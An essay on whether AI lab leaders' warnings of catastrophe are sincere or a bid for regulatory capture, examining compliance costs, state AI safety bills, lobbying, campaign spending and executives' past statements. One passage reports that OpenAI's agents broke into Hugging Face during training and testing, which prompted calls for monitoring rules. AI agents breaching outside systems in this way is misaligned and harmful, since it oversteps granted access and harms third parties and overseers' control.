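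A rule can have both sincere and greedy supporters. In 1983 Bruce Yandle gave the example of laws that close liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported them because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers because they sold more whisky when the shops were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that also enriched the bootleggers. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen cast people who campaign against extinction from AI as the Baptists, and chief executives who hope for a cartel of "government-blessed AI vendors" as the bootleggers.

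In Yandle's account, Baptists support limits on alcohol sales for moral reasons and bootleggers support them for profit, but Amodei could have both kinds of motive. If both would lead him to support a rule, his support doesn't show which is stronger. We learn more from his position on details where the two motives would lead to different choices. Baptists and bootleggers both want the shops closed, but only the Baptists want the police to arrest bootleggers. Likewise, a lab that mainly fears catastrophe should favour rules that restrict its own most valuable work.

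### A rule that costs $20 million

Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $20 million a year on tests, audits and paperwork. A company with annual revenue of $68 billion would spend 0.03 percent of that revenue to comply. A company with $500 million would spend 4 percent, and a startup with $50 million would spend 40 percent and probably close.

Now suppose the law exempts developers with revenue below $500 million, a threshold California used in its 2025 law on frontier models. The startup pays nothing, so the giant gains no advantage over it. The burden is now heaviest for a company just above the threshold. If its profit margin is 10 percent, the rule's $20 million cost equals two-fifths of its $50 million profit. A company with revenue of $499 million has a reason to stop growing or sell itself to a larger one, because another $1 million in sales would add $20 million in costs.

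Lawmakers could remove this jump by charging each company in proportion to its revenue. At the giant's rate of 0.03 percent, the company at the threshold would pay about $150,000. But its audit might still cost millions, so the government or the largest developers would have to pay the difference.

The giant wouldn't gain much by driving out small startups. Suppose it keeps 30 cents of every extra dollar of sales as profit. If the $50 million startup closes and all its customers move to the giant, the giant earns another $15 million, which is less than the $20 million it spends on complying. If two such startups close, it comes out $10 million ahead, a trivial sum for a company of that size. Regulatory capture becomes worthwhile only if the rule stops a startup that would have grown into a serious competitor. An exemption that ends at $500 million might do that, because the startup would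 lose the exemption just as it began to compete seriously with the giant.

### Who would Amodei's rules hurt?

Amodei's November essay proposes five kinds of rule, which Parekh says would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would have to assess a model's risks each time they began to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed private testers would test the models, with the power to block training as well as release.
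- Outside evaluators would work inside each lab with the access of an employee, as supervisors do in some banks.
- A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Nobody could train or deploy a model beyond certain levels of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

Much like the $20 million rule, risk assessments and testing fees would take a larger share of revenue from a small developer than from Google, if the law covered the small developer at all. Requiring embedded evaluators would fit the theory of raising rivals' costs even better. Anthropic already has them, so the requirement would cost it almost nothing extra, while its competitors would have to catch up. Karpf complains that Amodei wants the government to impose the testing and auditing that Anthropic has already adopted. But a company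 that adopted a safeguard out of conviction would also want its rivals to have it, so we can't infer much about Amodei's motives from this.

The waiting period would cost the leaders far more. According to Parekh, Amodei notes that only a few months usually separate the American labs, and that their lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. Two 90-day waits in a year add up to about six months. In the worst case, if all progress stopped during the waits, an American lab could lose its whole lead over a Chinese developer that didn't wait. Even if the delay cost a company with $68 billion in revenue only 1 percent of its sales, the company would lose $680 million, 34 times the cost of complying in the example.

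How much the wait would hurt a trailing company depends on how the law defines "significantly more capable". If the wait applies only to models that beat every other company's, a trailing company never has to wait and gains time to catch up. If it applies to any model that beats the same company's last one, the trailing company waits as often as the leader and finds it harder to catch up.

The limits on capability would also affect the leaders first. By the time a slower company reached the same level, testers would have more experience and the leaders might have published safeguards it could copy. Developers of open weights would be worse off, because if a model had to be secure against theft before deployment, a company that meant to give the weights away might be unable to comply however much it spent.

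A lab that only wanted to burden its rivals could have proposed the assessments and evaluators without the wait, so the proposals are some evidence against the charge that the concerned leaders seek regulatory capture. A cynic could reply that Congress may drop the expensive wait and pass only the cheaper rules on assessments and evaluators, so it matters which rules the company actually lobbies for.

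Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) accepts that a federal law could override state laws on the specific safety matters it covers. In November, Amodei said, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that any federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Stricter state laws would cost Anthropic money, but they might hurt a startup more, because a company with a large legal department can follow fifty different sets of rules much more easily.

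### What about small custom models?

Sacks complained in November that Amodei's plan wouldn't work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses use. Anthropic can assess one family of models and sell it to every customer. A company that builds a separate model for each of 50 clients might need 50 assessments, which would cost $50 million if each one cost $1 million.

If the law covered only companies near the frontier, it would not apply to these models. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports Sacks's claim in October that Anthropic had written a bill then circulating in Congress. The bill would treat a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. The leading models take about 100 times that much computing, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI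 Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but he said it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

A small model would still usually fall below the threshold. Engineers often estimate the computing needed for training by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, then by six. By this method, training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of the threshold. Adapting it to a bank's documents with another billion tokens adds a ten-thousandth as many operations.

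Sacks's objection is much stronger if the law also counts the computing that somebody else used to train the original model. A startup that adapted an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cross the threshold without doing any frontier training of its own. He is also right about "eventually". If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $20 million today will cost $5 million in four years, and many more companies will be able to afford it.

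Lawmakers could deal with most of this by counting only a company's own computing and exempting companies below a certain size. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed something similar in its Advanced AI Framework. The framework would cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks and use revenue and spending thresholds to identify very large developers. The spending threshold matters because a lab might raise $2 billion and train a dangerous model before it sold anything. Amodei has also repeatedly said regulation should spare smaller companies that aren't at the frontier, as Lawfare notes.

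VandeHei and Allen point out, however, that safety campaigners have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that users can download and alter until few safeguards remain. A law that exempted enough small developers to satisfy Sacks fully would therefore miss some of the models that worry these campaigners.

### Would a sensible company try this?

Lovely's main reply to the cynics is that if warning of extinction served the industry, more of its leaders would do it. When he wrote in December 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and their leaders mostly dismissed the risk of extinction or said nothing about it. Musk was the only current head of a large technology company who had explicitly called AI an existential risk.

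This is a good answer to people who accuse the whole industry of a conspiracy. It's less convincing against Ng or Sacks, whose theory is that only frontier companies benefit. In their view, Huang and Zuckerberg stay calm because rules for frontier models would hurt them.

Alexander more bluntly calls such a plot "incredibly dumb". One reason is that people who believe a product might kill everyone may ask their government to ban it. Italy and Germany, for example, shut down their nuclear plants instead of leaving a few trusted companies with a profitable monopoly. Italy closed its remaining reactors after Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany shut its last ones in 2023.

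A lab that wanted to profit from fear would have to frighten Congress enough that it burdened small developers, but not so much that it stopped large ones. Amodei's stated position falls within those limits, since he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". But he can't control how frightened people become, and people who accept his account of the danger may not accept his view that careful companies can manage it.

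The warnings had not won the labs much favour in Washington by late 2026 either. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and the White House were losing patience with AI leaders, who had become a political liability. Trump had called the fears a hoax, and his adviser was attacking Anthropic by name. A company that cared only about favourable rules would probably have chosen a message the president liked better.

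The warnings may have had little commercial effect either way. EconoTimes reported that the brokerage Wedbush didn't expect Amodei's November essay to change Anthropic's revenue or its need for computing much in the near term. That counts against the idea that warnings are a way to make money, but it also means they may not cost Anthropic enough to prove that Amodei is sincere.

### Sincere, but should we trust him?

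Karpf believes Amodei means what he says but doesn't want him to design the rules. Karpf wrote in September that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf called Amodei's plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic" and expected him to revise them if they hindered the company.

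Karpf's "all" was too strong once Amodei had proposed the waiting period. Karpf also accused Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself. That accusation fits the voluntary commitments in the September essay much better than the binding law Amodei asked for in November.

Karpf's worry about the evaluators is harder to answer. If Anthropic pays them as well as its own staff, they will depend on the company they are supposed to check, but if someone else pays them a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it approved before Enron collapsed. In an experiment by Moore and colleagues, auditors who only imagined working for a company approved its accounts more often, so evaluators with a desk at Anthropic could well become biased without noticing.

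Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". A law could fix this more easily than it could fix the gap in pay. Banks pay fees to the US agency that supervises national banks, but its examiners work for the government, and a bank can't dismiss one whose findings it dislikes. Amodei uses bank supervision as his model, so he would have little reason to object to evaluators with the same independence.

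Timothy Noah (2026) takes a similar position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*. He thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but he wouldn't leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone who agrees with him can accept Amodei's warning and still ask Congress to choose the thresholds, pay the evaluators and decide which models to block.

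## Do the companies lobby as the charges against them predict?

Amodei's November plan includes a waiting period that would hurt Anthropic, but an executive can recommend such a rule in an essay with little risk that his company will ever have to obey it. A letter to a governor who is about to sign or veto a bill matters more because it might change the law.

The charges against the two camps lead to three predictions. If the labs warn of catastrophe in order to capture regulators, they should press for binding rules that smaller rivals can't escape. If they warn only for show, they should praise regulation in general but oppose each binding rule when it is close to passing. And if the skeptics' doubts protect their income, their companies should spend the most on fighting rules that affect their own business, such as limits on open weights for Meta. Critics of the labs can't make both of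 the first two predictions about the same bill, because a company can't push a bill through and try to kill it at the same time.

The table covers four state bills on catastrophic risk and the main attempt in Congress to block such laws.

| Measure | Main requirements | Who was exempt | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta and Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Safety plan, ability to shut a model down, yearly audit | Developers of models that cost under $100 million to train | Qualified support after amendments | Opposed | Opposed |
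| SB 53, California, 2025 | Published safety framework, incident reports | Developers with revenue of $500 million or less, from most duties | Supported | Lobbied against | Mild approval from Meta |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Much the same as SB 53 in its final form | As in SB 53 | Supported the final form | Supported the final form | Their trade groups opposed the original |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | As in SB 53 | Supported | Supported | No public position; trade groups opposed |
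| Federal moratorium, 2025 | A ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws | General laws not aimed at AI | Opposed | Had asked for relief from state laws | Lobbied for it |

### Two letters on one day

California's SB 1047 was the first of these bills and by far the strictest. If a developer had broken the bill's rules and a disaster had followed, the state could have fined the developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum fine would have been $100 million.

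In July 2024 Anthropic told state senator Scott Wiener that it would support his bill, SB 1047, only if he amended it. The company mainly wanted to stop the state from punishing developers before any harm had occurred. Wiener made many of the changes. On August 21 Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he added that Anthropic wasn't certain. Musk, whose own lab would have had to comply, backed the bill a few days later.

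On the day of Amodei's letter, OpenAI sent Wiener one opposing the bill. It argued that the federal government should handle the risks of frontier models, and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta objected mainly to its effect on open-weight models. A developer can't know what people will do with a model they download, so a company that might be held responsible for their actions would be reluctant to release one. Wiener had already limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but this only partly addressed Meta's concern.

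Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. One reason he gave was that it covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Anthropic had not asked Wiener to include the smaller ones.

Anthropic's amendments did make the bill easier on Anthropic. The company argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the law should punish bad outcomes instead of prescribing methods. That makes sense for a cyberattack that costs $500 million, but much less sense for the disasters Amodei worries about most, because there might be no court left to impose a fine.

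### Weaker bills won more support

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a much less demanding bill. It makes the largest developers explain publicly how they assess catastrophic risks and protect their models from theft. They must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The bill included no shutdown or audit requirement and capped fines at $1 million. Anthropic endorsed it on September 8, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

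In June 2025, New York legislators passed an early, tougher version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of mass harm. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle according to the privacy professionals' group IAPP, wrote to the legislature's leaders to oppose the bill, arguing that it would effectively stop developers from releasing open frontier models in the state. National Law Review reported that Tech:NYC, which represents Google and Meta, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) found that the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were behind a "lobbying blitz" for a veto.

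Anthropic did not fight for this version either. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, said in June that the company had no official position, and worried that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. If Anthropic wanted to burden smaller companies, it would be strange for Clark to raise that concern.

In December Hochul replaced the bill with text that resembled SB 53 almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The American Prospect reported that her draft cut the maximum fine to $1 million, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also reported that Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill, had recently held a fundraiser for her. When Hochul signed the law, OpenAI and Anthropic said they supported it, and Tech:NYC (2025) called the alignment with California "a positive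 step".

By then, supporting the law cost very little. A company with annual revenue of $68 billion takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. San Francisco Public Press argued that technology lobbyists had failed to get a single national standard but had won something almost as good, matching state laws they had helped shape. If so, the industry did capture the rules, but it did so by making them light for everyone, which is nearly the opposite of what Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting.

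Illinois then went further than either state. Its SB 315 requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour. Trade groups opposed the bill. NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, asked legislators to reject it or at least remove the audits. Its *NC Testimony opposing Illinois SB 315* (2026) warned that large incumbents could absorb the costs more easily than startups. Google, Meta and xAI did not immediately respond when a reporter asked for their own views.

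Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few lawyers or none. But companies with less than $500 million in revenue don't need an audit, and a startup with few lawyers is unlikely to earn that much. Kudon's better argument was that $500 million would soon not be much money in AI. He also shared Sacks's worry about small companies that adapt large open models. His coalition has a wealthy backer, Andreessen Horowitz, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

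The audit is fairly mild. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own published framework. A lab that promised only that it "may" consult outside experts would pass easily, whatever its models can do, while a lab that promised to test every model for its ability to help make a virus would have to show that it had done so. Late amendments, which drew on requests from a state agency, a safety group, Senate Republicans and Anthropic, also delayed the audits and clarified that the law created no new civil liability.

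### Overriding the states

Companies that dislike state laws can also ask Congress to override them, which lawyers call preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Meta, Google and Microsoft were pushing for the ban on enforcement, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. Amodei argued against the ban in the New York Times in June, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it from the bill.

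Anthropic would accept preemption by a federal safety law, but the 2025 ban on state rules offered no federal rules to replace them. President Trump tried something similar that December with an executive order announcing support for a "minimally burdensome" national regime, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

In 2025, Nvidia put much of its effort into opposing a different proposal, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip designers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China. Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. Unlike that proposal, none of the four state bills would have restricted what Nvidia could sell or to whom.

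### Who paid for the 2026 elections?

In August 2025 a group of AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network had $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back.

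The main committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, nearly all of it from four people, according to federal filings in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each. The network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April.

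In September 2025 Meta launched its own committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, to fight state AI laws it considered too strict. It had already announced another for California. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections, starting in Texas and Illinois. Illinois still passed SB 315 a few months later.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a non-profit, and another $20 million in July. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) lists the group's aims, including more openness from AI companies, export controls on chips and no preemption without a strong federal standard. Anthropic (2026) says the group may not use either gift to influence an election. But a group that receives $20 million for public education can spend more of its other donors' money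 on candidates, which weakens the condition. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the super PACs linked to the group.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this on one candidate for Congress in New York, Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent against him, its rivals spent for him, and he lost in June.

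After that, the AI groups spent more cautiously. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, and campaign-finance experts told him that the groups had noticed how much voters disliked AI. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans they did support lost. White (2026) estimates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the crypto and AI industries spent a combined $250 million, about $170 million of it from crypto, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI.

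### OpenAI changes sides

For several years OpenAI publicly asked for regulation while privately resisting it. In 2022 it sent European officials a paper arguing that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. Time magazine published the paper the next year, soon after Altman had urged senators to license powerful models. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws if they voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. That August it wrote to Newsom about SB 53, suggesting that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

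OpenAI's most awkward position was its support, in April 2026, for another Illinois bill, SB 3444. The bill would have protected a frontier developer from liability for a disaster that killed or seriously injured 100 people or more, as long as the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported a different bill.

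Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, later said the company's blanket support had been an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Large companies do make such mistakes, but the shield was the bill's most important provision, and in April a spokesperson had defended the bill's approach as a way to reduce serious harm.

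OpenAI's position shifted quickly that summer. On July 15 Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised the laws in California, New York and Illinois but warned other states against "policy creep". He also thought highly technical reviews were a job for federal experts. In late August, a month after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company asked California to toughen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor new models during training and testing, which is when the attack had happened.

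In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on September 9, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He endorsed four more California bills, including two on independent assessors and auditors, and admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before. All four had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support came too late to shape them but could still help to prevent a veto. He was less frank about SB 53, which he listed among the laws that OpenAI "has supported" even though the company had lobbied against it a year earlier.

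OpenAI may simply have changed its mind about monitoring after an attack by its own agents, which would be a good reason to do so. Lehane also said that a recent jump in capabilities had led the company to reconsider. Commercial interest could also explain the change. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a company that has just taken on such costs would like its rivals to bear them too. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a smaller AI company and thinks the rules could form a "moat" around OpenAI, although he accepts that they may also be necessary. OpenAI had made the same point about smaller companies in its 2025 letter to Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

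But Lehane wanted the national rules to apply only to a few well-funded laboratories, so the rivals that would have to pay for new monitoring are companies such as Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which can afford it.

Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, points out that Lehane was praising state laws while Brockman, OpenAI's president, was funding a super PAC that wanted Congress to override them. The two efforts conflict less than they seem to, because Lehane wants states to copy one another until Congress adopts the common text, a strategy he calls "reverse federalism", and preemption would then stop any state from adding to it. The money spent against Bores is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's support for the law he wrote.

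### An accord for both camps

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Pichai and Zuckerberg. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a committee of directors to read the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It said it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

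The companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to, so signing the accord required little of them. Huang and Amodei both signed even though they disagreed about almost everything else that month, and we can't tell from their signatures what either wanted. The labs' next actions are more informative. A lab that warned only for show could have pointed to the accord and stopped asking for legislation, but Amodei and OpenAI both proposed stricter rules in November.

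An earlier arrangement looks more like regulatory capture. In August the government agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, and kept the rules private. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy about this. But if the arrangement put them at a disadvantage, it favored skeptics' companies as well as the labs that warn of catastrophe.

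### Which predictions held?

Anthropic supported the final version of all four state bills, so the prediction that it would oppose binding rules when they were close to passing was wrong. A weaker version of the charge has some support, because Anthropic backed SB 1047 only after Wiener had softened it and the RAISE Act only after Hochul had done the same.

The capture prediction also matched the evidence poorly, because every one of these bills exempted small developers and Anthropic never tried to remove the exemptions. Anthropic's position on export controls fits the prediction better, because it wants tighter limits on the chips that its Chinese competitors can buy, and these limits cost Anthropic nothing. But Anthropic also has a security argument for the limits, which many people with no shares in an AI company accept.

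Until 2025, OpenAI behaved much as one would expect if its warnings were for show, but since the summer of 2026 it has not. Google's behavior fits that pattern for longer. Hassabis and Pichai have both spoken about losing control of AI, yet Google opposed SB 1047 and lobbied for the federal moratorium. In late 2025, Google's parent company and Meta were focusing their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

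The prediction about skeptics held for Nvidia, which fought hardest over chip exports, and for Andreessen Horowitz, whose startups would suffer most if states kept adding rules. It also held for Meta, at least in its arguments about open weights. But Google and OpenAI fought SB 1047 too, and neither depended on publishing its best models. Large companies usually resist new regulation, so Meta might have lobbied in much the same way even if Zuckerberg had deeply feared that AI would cause human extinction.

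Lobbying records are evidence of a company's policy, which its chief executive's beliefs only partly shape. At a company as large as Google, one worried executive may not make the final decision. Hassabis runs the AI laboratory, but the company's lobbyists also represent its search, advertising and cloud businesses.

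## Do executives' views change when their interests change?

A company's lobbyists serve many interests, so an executive's own statements over the years are a better guide to his beliefs than the company's lobbying. If money produced his view of catastrophic risk, he should have adopted it after he gained a financial interest in it, and it should weaken once he loses that interest. If he held the view first, it should appear in his talks or writing from before he had the interest, and he should keep it after the interest ends.

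The test is hard to apply because AI was changing too. Suppose a researcher rates her worry about catastrophe at 3 out of 10, joins a lab whose leaders warn about it, and two years later rates it at 7. Over the same two years, a friend who stayed at a university went from 3 to 6. The job probably accounts for only one of the researcher's four points, since her friend gained three without it. A change of view is therefore suspicious mainly when people whose interests stayed the same didn't also change their minds.

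### Amodei before he had a company

Alexander argues, against people who see a corporate plot, that the leaders who warn about AI were already doing so before they had AI companies. His earliest evidence for Amodei is a conversation on October 27, 2013, when Amodei was a biophysicist at Stanford. Amodei and three others met Eliezer Yudkowsky to discuss the strategy of MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute. Yudkowsky had argued for years that a superintelligent machine might destroy humanity.

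Amodei took the subject seriously but disagreed with much of what Yudkowsky feared. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that makes people happy only because it is trying to make them smile. Once it became powerful enough, it might cover the universe with smiling faces instead of making people happy. In a summary that everyone present approved before MIRI (2014) published it, Amodei and the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt called this kind of failure implausible. In MIRI's transcript, Amodei objected that such an AI would have "a very brittle model of the world". He suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world would fail first because they misunderstood it. Yudkowsky replied that an AI has to work in order to be safe, but that working doesn't make it safe.

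The conversation is good evidence that Amodei was interested in the danger in 2013, but not that he was alarmed by it. His own account fits this better than Alexander's. Amodei writes that he joined the field in 2014 to speed up medical research and soon realized that AI would also bring serious risks. His worry seems to have grown after he began earning a living from AI, but years before he had a company that could profit from rules on its rivals.

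In 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about practical accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase that is in its way. In July 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he mainly worked on safety, on a team that so far consisted of him and Paul Christiano. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety to be first, and hoped to get them to cooperate.

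That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI labs could form a coalition and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

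*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of wanting to concentrate technological and economic power in Anthropic. But Amodei had been looking for a way to make rival labs cooperate since 2017, four years before Anthropic existed, so protecting Anthropic's lead can't have been his original reason for seeking cooperation.

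Amodei's actions at OpenAI are harder to interpret. In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao writes that he wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand chips at once, while some colleagues preferred to go more gradually. He argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that the lead would give the company time for safety work. That plan makes sense for someone who fears a race, but it also helped to start one, and it let an ambitious researcher build the largest language model in the world.

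### Altman and Musk before OpenAI

In February 2015, ten months before he and Musk announced OpenAI, Altman was running Y Combinator, a company that funds startups. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a post on his personal blog, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that the machine might wipe people out without being evil, because some other goal required the resources they were using, much as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands without wishing them harm. Many people accepted the danger but assumed that nobody would build such a machine for a very long time, which he called "sloppy, dangerous thinking".

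In June Altman told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", though there would be great companies in the meantime. He said that if he were President Obama, he would spend perhaps $100 billion on safety research. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) adds that Altman had recently invested in a company doing such research, so he already had a small financial reason to want people to take the subject seriously.

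A hostile reader could see the February post as an attempt to impress Musk, who was already warning about AI and would soon help fund OpenAI. Musk later made a similar accusation in court, claiming that Altman had exploited his fears. We can't rule this out, but in the second part of the post Altman asked governments to regulate the development of superhuman AI. He would have had little reason to ask for that if he were only trying to win over a backer for a new lab.

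Musk has given much the same warning from more commercial positions than anyone else in the dispute. In 2014, when he had no lab, he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably our biggest existential threat. At the dinner with Zuckerberg, he argued that AI was improving so quickly that it might become dangerous before anyone noticed. He kept warning after he helped found OpenAI, after he left its board in 2018, and after he started a competitor in 2023.

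By September 2026 Musk had another interest. Berkowitz points out that Anthropic was a major customer for the computing capacity in Musk's data centres, so when Musk wrote "Dario is right", he was agreeing with the head of a company that paid him a great deal of money. Those payments might explain the endorsement, but they can't account for the fear, which he had expressed for twelve years.

### Skeptics who were already rich

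Zuckerberg and Bezos have also long held consistent views, which is evidence that they are sincere, for the same reason. At the 2014 dinner, Zuckerberg and his researchers told Musk that neural networks were a long way from superintelligence. They said DeepMind's systems could score points in simple video games but were useless for anything else, and that people could shut them down as easily as they could turn off a car.

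In 2016, Zuckerberg called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Lovely quotes him as arguing that machines would go on serving humans "unless we really mess something up". He also thought that blocking AI would be one of the worst things anyone could do for the world, because self-driving cars would prevent accidents and AI would help doctors treat patients. A decade later, after Meta had stopped publishing its best models' weights, he was still surprised by the talk of doom. Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018, five years before Amazon first invested in Anthropic.

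However, neither man left a record of his views from before he had a business interest in AI. By 2016 Zuckerberg had run Facebook for twelve years, and the company had opened its AI laboratory in 2013. Amazon had been renting out computing power since 2006. We can compare Amodei's views as a biophysicist with his views as a chief executive, but we can't do the same for Zuckerberg because nobody seems to have asked him about superintelligence when he was a student.

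Because of that gap, we can't tell whether Zuckerberg's and Bezos's businesses influenced their first opinions, but it isn't evidence that either man was insincere. Their confidence was also easier to defend then than it is now, because AI was so limited. Even Altman wrote in the February post that machines smarter than people were "probably still somewhat far away".

### Altman's warnings fade and return

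In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman told an audience of technology investors that the bad outcome of AI would be "lights-out for all of us" (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both*). That May, a senator read him his sentence about the greatest threat to humanity and guessed that he had been thinking of jobs. Altman talked about jobs in his answer and did not mention extinction. Two weeks later, he signed the statement on extinction risk.

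Sam Altman became more optimistic in autumn 2023. In a November interview, shortly before OpenAI's board briefly fired him, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." He told a panel that current models were fine and that the industry probably didn't need heavy regulation "for the next couple of generations". His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* named only one risk, disruption to employment. In December 2024 he predicted that human-level AI would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less".

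In April 2026, Altman still sounded hopeful in *Our principles* (2026), describing a future of "widespread flourishing" that was not guaranteed. In late August, he told a podcaster he worried about a handful of companies or people controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026).

Less than three weeks later, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). He endorsed Amodei's call the next day. In *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, Scribner (2026) quotes a post in which Altman put the loss of human control alongside the concentration of power and called it "unacceptable". In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*,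 Landymore (2026) mocked him, after he asked for limits on superintelligence in November, for worrying about something he was in a position to stop.

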